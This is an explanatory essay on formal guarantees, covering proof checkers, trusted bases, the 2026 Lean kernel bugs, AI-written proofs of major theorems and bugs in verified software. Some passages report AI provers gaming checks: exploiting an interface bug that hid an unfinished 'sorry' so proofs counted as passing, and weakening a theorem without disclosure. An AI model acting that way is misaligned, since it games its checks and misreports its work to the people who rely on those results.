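# Degrees of assurance from different types of formal guarantee

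## What a formal guarantee consists of

A formal guarantee consists of a precise claim about a system, the argument or calculation that supports the claim, and the assumptions it depends on. The system may be a program, a chip, a neural network or an aircraft's controller. Engineers want guarantees because a system that passes every test can still fail in a situation that nobody tested.

The best-known source of guarantees is formal verification, which the glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025) defines as the use of mathematical techniques to prove or disprove properties of a computer system or of its formal model. For decades it was rare because it took so much work. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the innermost part of an operating system, which took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify. AI systems that write proofs are now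 reducing that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Guarantees can also come from failure rates that engineers infer from random samples, or from estimates that some researchers calculate from a system's internal structure.

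A guarantee differs from assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim is true of the system in use. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by AI safety researchers, treats assurance as the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended, including both verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). A guarantee mostly helps with verification, so a system can have an excellent guarantee of a property its users do not need.

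### A network with two units

A very small neural network is enough to show most of the ideas. A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function, often the one called ReLU: ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The two-unit network takes two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, and computes

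f(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

At most one of the two terms is above zero, and that term equals the distance between x and y, so the network outputs that distance. For example, when x = 0.7 and y = 0.2, the units give 0.5 and 0, and the output is 0.5. The largest possible output is 1, which the network reaches when one input is 0 and the other is 1.

Consider two claims about it:

- The output never exceeds 1.
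- The output never exceeds 0.99.

The claim with the bound of 1 is true, but the claim with 0.99 is false for a small fraction of inputs. If all possible inputs are drawn as a square with sides of length 1, the output exceeds 0.99 only in two opposite corners, each a triangle with two sides of length 0.01 and an area of 0.00005. Together the triangles cover 0.0001 of the square, so the claim fails on average once in 10,000 uniformly random inputs. A tester who runs 1,000 such inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

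Both of these are worst-case claims, because "never exceeds" applies to every input in a stated set, and one bad input refutes them. An average-case claim concerns the average result, or how often a result occurs, when inputs follow some probability distribution. For example, "the output exceeds 0.99 on one input in 10,000" is true for uniform inputs but may not be true for others. If x is instead uniform between 0.99 and 1, and y is uniform between 0 and 0.01, the same network's output exceeds 0.99 half the time.

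An average-case claim can be proved as well as estimated by sampling. The figure of one in 10,000 above follows from plane geometry and is as certain as the bound of 1. A claim's content is separate from the method used to support it, and later sections apply several methods to the same two claims about this network.

### The parts

Every guarantee has a specification, the exact written statement of the property the system should have. It also has a system model, the mathematical description that the proof or calculation is about, as well as a range of inputs that it covers and a set of assumptions. Many guarantees also have a certificate, an object such as a proof that lets someone else check the claim without redoing the search for it, and a checker, the program that accepts or rejects the certificate.

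Certificates are useful because checking one can take far less work than finding it. A tester trying to refute the claim about 0.99 might run thousands of inputs before finding one that fails, but anyone given the input x = 1, y = 0 can confirm the failure with a single evaluation.

Lim and colleagues describe in detail how Anthropic and its partner Theorem produced their library proofs, and the same parts appear there at full scale. The pipeline starts with a fuzz harness, a short program that developers already maintain to feed a library random data and see whether it crashes. It compiles the library and harness into a single program for the RISC-V family of processors, then combines that program with a mathematical description of the processor and operating system to generate the theorem that the program never crashes. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant (software for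 writing and checking proofs step by step). Rocq's kernel, a small part of the software, makes the final decision to accept or reject the proof.

| Part | Two-unit network, bound of 1 | Proofs for open-source libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | f(x, y) ≤ 1 | The program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions |
| System model | The formula for f, in exact arithmetic | The machine code, with descriptions of RISC-V and of single-threaded Linux processes |
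| Inputs covered | Every x and y between 0 and 1 | Every input smaller than 64 MB |
| Certificate | The larger input is at most 1 and the smaller at least 0, so they differ by at most 1 | A Rocq proof, typically of about 600,000 lines |
| Checker | The reader | The Rocq kernel |
| Assumptions | The software in use computes f and receives only inputs in range | Real processors and operating systems behave as described; the harness expresses what correct behaviour is |

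The entry about the harness may need closer scrutiny than it appears to. Lim and colleagues construct a small library whose harness opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it. The proof succeeds for every input up to the size limit, but the library wrongly limits each read to the total length of the stream instead of the part that remains. If a client reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The proof is correct, but its theorem covers only programs that read once, and ordinary clients read repeatedly.

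A specification can also misstate what people want. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. If a fault occurred, the computer running a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean software values such as valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. A proof that the program met the requirement as the programmers understood it would have been correct but would not have prevented the accident.

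### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A method for establishing claims is sound if, given its assumptions, it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it can establish every true claim of the kind it handles. For proof systems, the lecture slides *Soundness and Completeness of Axiomatic Semantics* define soundness as everything provable being true, and completeness as everything true being provable. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, compares program analysis to a bank that screens card payments. Customers complain when the bank lets fraud through, which is a failure of soundness, and when it blocks their own card in a foreign hotel, which is a failure of completeness.

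Soundness is easy to achieve alone, by rejecting every claim, and so is completeness, by accepting every claim. Random testing is an unsound way to establish worst-case claims, because a tester who accepts any claim that survives a thousand random inputs will usually accept the false claim about 0.99. An incomplete method may fail to establish a true claim, so the user learns little when it fails. For programs in general, no automatic method can be sound, complete and certain to finish, for reasons covered in the section on automatic verification.

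A guarantee is sound only relative to its trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not itself establish. For the library proofs, Lim and colleagues include the harness and the theorem statement, the description of the processor and operating system, and the Rocq checker together with the compiler, operating system and hardware on which it runs. The 600,000 lines of proof are not part of the trusted base because a sound checker rejects them if they contain an error, so it does not matter who or what wrote them.

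The theorem statement is easy to overlook. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs (which show cryptographically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else), points out that a vacuous or misstated theorem passes the kernel but establishes nothing. An example for the two-unit network is "for all x and y between 0 and 1, if x is greater than 2, the output is at most 0.99." This theorem is true because no input satisfies the condition, and any proof assistant would accept a proof of it. The survey also notes that the trusted base varies with the system and the approach, so two results called "verified" may rest on very different assumptions.

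*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports proofs about cryptographic code in the programming language Rust. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean can recheck the theorems, but human reviewers still have to compare the formal specification with the published standard and judge whether the proved properties are the right ones. Users must also trust the Rust compiler. The proofs do not cover leaks of secrets through side channels, such as the time a computation takes.

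### What "how sure are we?" runs together

Someone who asks how sure we are of a guarantee may want to know how strong the claim is, how likely the argument for it is to be wrong, or how well the model fits the real system. The answers can differ widely for a single guarantee.

One claim is logically stronger than another if it implies the other but not vice versa. "The output never exceeds 1" is stronger than both "the output never exceeds 2" and "the output exceeds 1 on at most one input in 10,000". Many pairs of claims cannot be ranked this way. For example, a bound on a network's output and a proof that a library never crashes concern different things, and neither implies the other.

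The reliability of the argument is a different matter, and for very small probabilities it can swamp the number that the argument delivers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being right. The report supplies only the probability of X given A, while the reader wants the probability of X:

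P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, and the total probability of catastrophe is just over that, a thousand times the figure in the report. The assumed rate of flaws is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed arguments never lead to a retraction. Their reasoning also applies to proofs of impossibility. An argument that X cannot happen sets P(X | A) to zero, but P(X) can still be above zero. If the claimed probability is 10%, however, the correction is too small to matter.

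Machine checking reduces this kind of doubt more than any other measure, because it removes nearly all the slips that people make in long derivations. It does not check whether the model fits the world. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation from errors of model and of theory, and give the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as an example of a model error. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the decay of lithium-7, which correct arithmetic would not have fixed.

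*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee for computers that control physical equipment. An abstract guarantee is a property of the model and its design data, while an operational guarantee is a property of the real system in its environment. The operational guarantee follows if the abstract guarantee holds and the assumptions connecting the two are true of the particular deployment. If an assumption is false, the theorem remains valid but no longer supports any conclusion about the real system. The researchers extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, and found that authors seldom state their assumptions about neural components.

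Even the two-unit network has a gap of this sort. The proof that its output never exceeds 1 assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. The rounding is harmless here because standard rounding cannot push the difference of two numbers between 0 and 1 above 1, though someone had to check this separately. Shaw proposes keeping such matters apart with a record in which an engineer writes down each property's value, how credible that value is, and whether it came from a proof, a measurement or somebody's judgement.

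### The kinds of guarantee

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation, lists worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals as the formal guarantees available for AI systems, with monitoring of the running system as a complement. According to the report, testing and simulation are crucial in practice but provide no formal guarantee. Worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, but they can miss rare events, and they depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in use.

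The following sections divide the field more finely. In a machine-checked proof, a kernel confirms that every step follows from stated axioms. Proofs about running software apply the same standard to real programs and the machine code that processors execute. In automatic verification, a program searches for a proof or a counterexample with little human help. Some proofs accept a known, usually tiny, chance of error, or rest on an unproved mathematical assumption. A robustness certificate shows that a neural network's answer stays the same when its input changes by less than a stated amount. A statistical guarantee uses random samples to bound how often something happens, with a stated chance that the inference is wrong. A heuristic estimate is a number deduced from a system's structure using default assumptions, which later arguments may overturn. Guarantees relative to a world model depend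 on a mathematical description of the system's environment.

Whether this is a ranking is disputed. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) denies that logical and statistical guarantees lie on a single scale. A later section discusses the dispute.

All of these differ from an unverified estimate, which is a figure given without an argument that others can inspect. An experienced engineer might look at the two-unit network and judge that its output rarely exceeds 0.99. The engineer would be right for uniform inputs, but a colleague who doubted the judgment would have no steps or assumptions to check and would have to analyze the network from scratch.

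## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave to trust

In a machine-checked proof, software confirms every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Until recently, people wrote such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody is going to read all 13 million lines of that proof, so trust in the result has to rest on how the software works.

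### From script to proof term

Lean and Rocq use type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which every expression has a type. The number 3, for instance, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, called a proof term. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the proof term piece by piece and compares it with the theorem's statement.

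A proof term for the claim that the two-unit network's output never exceeds 1 is a function that takes two numbers x and y, together with proofs that each lies between 0 and 1, and returns a proof that f(x, y) ≤ 1. Users usually write a script of commands called tactics instead of writing out the term. Here the script might split the problem into the cases x ≤ y and y ≤ x, simplify each ReLU, and leave the rest to a tactic for linear arithmetic. When y ≤ x, the output is x − y, and the tactic must find that adding x ≤ 1 and −y ≤ 0 gives x − y ≤ 1. It then builds a term that records the addition. The kernel only checks that the recorded steps fit together, without repeating the search.

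A tactic can therefore contain bugs without endangering the result. If the arithmetic tactic added the inequalities wrongly, the kernel would reject the term. Rocq's *Introduction and Contents* describes the same arrangement, which lets users add their own tactics.

No script can prove that the network's output never exceeds 0.99 if the logic is consistent and the kernel implements it correctly. Mathematicians have good reason to trust the logic. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into the type theory behind Lean, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory. The kernel's correctness is a question about software, and it received more scrutiny in 2026 than ever before.

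### When the theorem is not the intended one

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement that somebody had to write. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a faulty statement in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean compiles the statement without an error message, although no proof of it would pass. A misstatement does more harm when it makes the theorem easier to prove.

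In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such errors in five collections of formal problems that researchers use to test AI provers. The collections held about 10,000 problems, counting the different versions in circulation. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, some of them about the same problem in several versions. For 398 of the warnings, the software could certify a defect, such as a counterexample or a set of contradictory hypotheses. Lean's conventions cause many of the errors. For example, division by zero gives 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0.

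A formal theorem can also be correct but weaker than the result it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an AI model, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries.

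Some theorem statements are so long that they need to be checked separately. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for a classification, because leaving out a group or defining it wrongly would probably make the theorem false. A proof would be poor evidence that a statement is correct if a mistake could make the theorem trivial.

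AI systems now often write intermediate statements as well as proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove that one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler, preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Human experts had spent several months on a proof about a related stage. Using that proof as a template, the model produced about 7,800 lines of Rocq in roughly 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided it and reviewed its output but wrote no proofs. The theorem covers only programs that terminate. The experts' proof had also covered programs that run forever, but the model found a counterexample showing that their technique does not work for this stage.

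That restriction is openly stated and has a mathematical reason. But a model that cannot finish a proof can also weaken the theorem without disclosing it, by adding a hypothesis or dropping a case, and Rocq will accept a proof of the weaker theorem. Someone who checks only whether Rocq accepted the proof will not notice the change. A reviewer can therefore skip the proofs, but has to read the final theorem and every definition it uses.

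A Lean proof does not necessarily confirm the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written argument. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the Lean proof still establishes it, but the written proof may be wrong. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its steps.

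### Extra axioms and false reports of success

Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. The first makes logically equivalent statements equal, the second allows a choice of an element from any nonempty type, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. The command #print axioms lists every axiom a theorem depends on. If the placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing part of the proof, the list includes an axiom named sorryAx.

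The tactic native_decide introduces a different kind of axiom. It compiles a yes-or-no calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as established. This is fast, but it adds Lean's entire compiler to the trusted base. Ilunga (2026) shows the danger in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. While experimenting with GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in the Lean function that extracts part of a text string. The function misbehaved when given an extremely large position, which was enough to produce a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's editor showed the proof as checked. The kernel was not at fault, and the proof's list of axioms revealed that it relied on native_decide.

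Sometimes the interface reports success for a theorem that the kernel has not properly checked. Before version 4.20.0, a Lean tactic called apply? could insert a hidden "sorry" and, because of a second error, suppress the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Vamshi and Yang audited the axioms behind every proof that a version of the same prover had produced for a set of competition problems (*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, 2026). When the prover had 128 attempts per problem, the audit removed 8 apparent successes from ordinary sampling and 19 from a tree search. All of them had compiled, and none contained the word "sorry". Developers train such provers by rewarding proofs that pass, so a prover can learn to exploit a loophole in the interface.

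### The kernel bugs of 2026

An axiom audit doesn't help if the kernel accepts a false proof. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the bug required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already fake a result in cruder ways.

The bug behind a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture was more serious. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, and replace n by 3n + 1 if it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof produced with AI assistance. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, the statement that has no valid proof and from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

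In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains the error. Users can define new types of data, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates a nested definition like this into simpler ones. If the definition had a parameter that none of its data fields mentioned, the parameter disappeared in translation and the kernel never checked its type. A malformed expression in that position could then lead the kernel to accept a proof of False. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but Lean also lets programs send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura rejected proposals to restrict this ability, because the front end is untrusted by design and an attacker could bypass it anyway by writing the compiled proof files directly.

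The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, already reported and since fixed. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Another kernel, lean4lean, shared the original bug because its author had ported that part of the code from Lean's kernel.

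The episode shows that the error rates of two kernels can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. If each kernel wrongly accepts one proof in a million, and the errors are independent, both will accept the same false proof once in a trillion. Copied code makes the errors dependent, as with lean4lean, and so does an adversary who knows both bugs and designs a false proof to exploit them. Independent kernels protect well against accidents and make attacks harder, but it is essential to use current versions of each.

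Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found further programming mistakes with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean (2026) lists twelve kernel changes for version 4.33.0. Two of them fixed soundness bugs that could also get past comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user ran an external kernel as well. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that other proof assistants saw a similar spike in bugs, but had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. The apply? proofs come close to an exception, although they exploited the interface, not the kernel.

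### Comparator and the verified kernels

Comparator takes a challenge file, which contains the theorem statements with "sorry" in place of proofs, and a proposed solution file. It checks that the solution proves exactly the statements in the challenge, using only permitted axioms, and passes the exported proof to one or more kernels. A person then has to read only the challenge and the definitions it depends on.

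Lean's developers also wanted a kernel with a proof of its own correctness, and they now have one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes its guarantee that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning it can all be interpreted as true statements about sets. The proposition False has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, and con-leche still checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

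The trusted base is smaller, but some trust is still required. Con-leche's correctness proof assumes that the set theory is consistent and relies on the official Lean kernel having checked it correctly. The running program also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To guard against bugs in these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to also be in the Rust compiler, so using both programs gives more protection than using either alone.

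### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

These tools had their hardest test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, equals zero. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such code: whether the formal theorem matches what mathematicians mean by it, whether Lean can compile the files, whether the files really prove that theorem, and whether the proof passes only because of a kernel bug.

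The match between the statements was unusually easy to judge. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before the proof existed. In that definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the known "trivial" zeros. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

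Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran checks with Claude Code and posted the results the same evening. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the proof, compiled without errors. The Riemann hypothesis and four further theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, which excludes both "sorry" and native_decide. Sutherland also confirmed that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones. Without this check, someone could have changed the definition of the zeta function and left the theorem looking the same. con-leche's comparison mode matched all five theorems against the challenge.

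Sutherland's results for the remaining question, about kernel bugs, stood as follows at 22:05 UTC:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Accepted the full exported proof in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Accepted every module, five of them only with a higher step limit |
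| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined, because they did not support one type used in the proof |
| Official Lean kernel on the full exported proof | Still running |
| comparator | Statements and axioms passed; kernels still running |

The older programs declined the file because they could not process it, and they had found no error in it. Still, this meant that con-ron gave no protection against a bug in Lean's compiler. Nanoda, written in Rust by a different author, provided much of that protection. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day, after comparator had confirmed the statement and the official kernel had accepted the exported proof.

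The theorem could now be false only if several separately written kernels share an error that this proof happens to trigger, or if Mathlib's definition or the underlying set theory is wrong. Few theorems of comparable depth have had such strong evidence within a day of being announced. Sutherland published the files, their hashes and the commands, so anyone with about 100 GB of memory can repeat the checks.

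### Proof as a social process

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against formal program verification on the ground that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process. Mathematicians read a proof, criticize it, generalize it and use it in other work, and they come to accept the theorem as true if it survives. The three argued that a proof too long and tedious to read never goes through this process, and so lacks what makes mathematicians believe a theorem.

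In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to AI-written proofs. They object that nobody can be sure a formal specification captures the intended problem, that using software to check software leads to an endless regress of trust, and that an unreadable proof is useless even if correct. Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, illustrates their point about specifications. V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, and for a solid shaped like a picture frame, V − E + F is 0. Mathematicians needed about a century of argument to find a definition of polyhedron that made the formula true.

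The 2026 cases give the specification objection a good deal of support, since it predicts exactly the kind of problem seen in the faulty benchmarks and the unaudited definitions of finite groups. For the Riemann hypothesis, though, people had written and published the few lines of definitions before there was any proof to check, and they did not have to repeat that social process for the 17 million lines of proof.

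DeMillo and Lipton are right that kernels have bugs and that checking a checker always means trusting something else, but they overstate the problem in two places. They attribute nanoda's failure on the Collatz proof to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, whereas de Moura traces it to two unrelated bugs. They also say that accepting a Lean proof means trusting the reasoning of the AI that wrote it, but a kernel makes that trust unnecessary. Their worry that an undetected flaw could spread through a whole library is fair, but proof terms are permanent records, so developers can recheck the entire library once they repair the kernel.

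Human checking can also miss errors. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for a proof to be checked in Lean because it was so complicated that he might have missed something (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Slides by Lean (2026) record that the team confirmed the proof with minor corrections and simplified it, so formalization can also help people understand a proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

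The complaint that holds up best is that machine-checked proofs are of limited use, because a certificate settles whether a theorem is true and mathematicians usually want to know more than that. Buzzard, who compiled the Fermat proof and had been leading a human effort to formalize the same theorem, said that the result tells us nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes theorems verified in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority. Repeating the checks would make that authority more trustworthy, but it wouldn't show Friedman why a theorem holds.

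The original target in 1979 was program verification, where this last complaint has much less force. People who use a verified library want it not to crash, and few of them care about the ideas in the proof. The specification objection is harder to answer for programs, because a large program seldom has a definition of correct behaviour as short and as widely agreed as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

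## Proofs about software as it runs

Verifying a program requires a specification, a semantics and a proof. The semantics is a mathematical account of what each instruction does and serves as the system model. Some languages have no such account. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, an old language still in wide use, which may lack both a formal semantics and the tools for building proofs on one.

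### From the network to a program

Suppose a programmer writes the two-unit network in C and avoids fractions by storing every number in thousandths, so that 0.7 becomes 700. The program computes x − y and y − x, replaces any negative result with 0, and adds the two results. With ordinary whole numbers, this gives the distance between x and y.

But suppose the programmer declares the variables as unsigned 32-bit integers, which cannot be negative. In C, subtraction then wraps around when the result would fall below zero. When x is 200 and y is 700, x − y is 4,294,966,796 instead of −500. ReLU leaves this number unchanged, and adding the other term, 500, wraps the sum around to 0. The program returns 0 for every pair of inputs.

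Someone who reasoned with ordinary whole numbers could prove that this program returns the distance. The proof would be valid for that semantics, but its conclusion would be false of the actual program. An accurate semantics of C would expose the mistake only if the specification required the program to return the distance. The broken program still satisfies the weaker specification that its output never exceeds 1,000 (the bound of 1, expressed in thousandths).

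Loops make program proofs harder because a loop may run any number of times. Suppose a repaired version runs the network on a list of input pairs and keeps the largest output. To prove that the result is at most 1,000, the user supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is "the largest output so far is at most 1,000". It is true at the start because the stored value is 0. Each pass either keeps that value or replaces it with a new output of at most 1,000, so the invariant is still true when the loop ends. Proving that the loop ends takes a separate argument, which is that the number of remaining pairs falls by one on each pass.

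The programming language Dafny uses an automatic solver for many of these steps. But according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users often have to write invariants and similar annotations themselves, which requires knowledge of logic that most developers lack.

### Source code and compiled code

A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor executes. A proof about source code relies on the semantics of the source language and assumes that the compiler preserves the program's meaning. A proof about the machine code needs neither, because its model describes the processor's instructions. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that one processor model can also serve for programs from many languages and compilers.

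In exchange, the proof becomes longer and applies to one compiled file on one type of processor. A new compiler version may produce a different file, which needs a new proof. The trusted base also includes descriptions of the processor and the operating system, which can be complicated. Leip's team works on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers, with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Before a program's own code starts, glibc runs a long start-up routine that compares pieces of text. On the team's processor, the comparison function has 316 instructions with 45 jumps. The equivalent in musl, a simpler C library, has 14 instructions with 4 jumps when compiled for RISC-V.

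The team published a proof covering runs of an x86 program from launch to exit. It assumes, among other things, that the processor matches the exact model in the team's development machine. The theorem also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, provided that what it does before the crash meets certain restrictions.

Another route is to use a verified compiler such as CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves in a way that the semantics of C allows for the source. Combining this with a proof about the source gives a guarantee about the compiled code. If both proofs use the same semantics of C, an error in that semantics cannot make the combined theorem false, because the semantics is only a step between the two proofs.

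### Where verified systems had bugs

The operating-system kernel seL4 set the standard for proofs of this kind. In 2009 its developers completed a proof of functional correctness, meaning that the C code does what its specification requires on every input. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, counts 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code, and puts the effort at half a person-day per line of code. The original proof relied on the C compiler, the hardware and the kernel's small amount of hand-written assembly code being correct. Researchers later extended the guarantee to the compiled code, so it no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

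CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the proof method, which is to show that the compiler translates each language construct correctly, then extend the result to whole programs by induction on their structure.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested how much this effort had achieved in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, and they compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at least once.

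Csmith also found errors in CompCert, but they were outside the proved part. Some were in the front end, which reads the source code and which no proof covered at the time. Others came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. After the developers fixed these, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more cases of CompCert producing wrong code. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster and which the proof covered, though it had found many in the middle stages of the other compilers.

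Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined three verified distributed systems for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several machines that have to stay in agreement even when messages get lost or machines fail. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that had been proved correct.

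The software that a verified program relies on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes feeding random data to a verified implementation of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program uses, and the proof had assumed that this code was correct.

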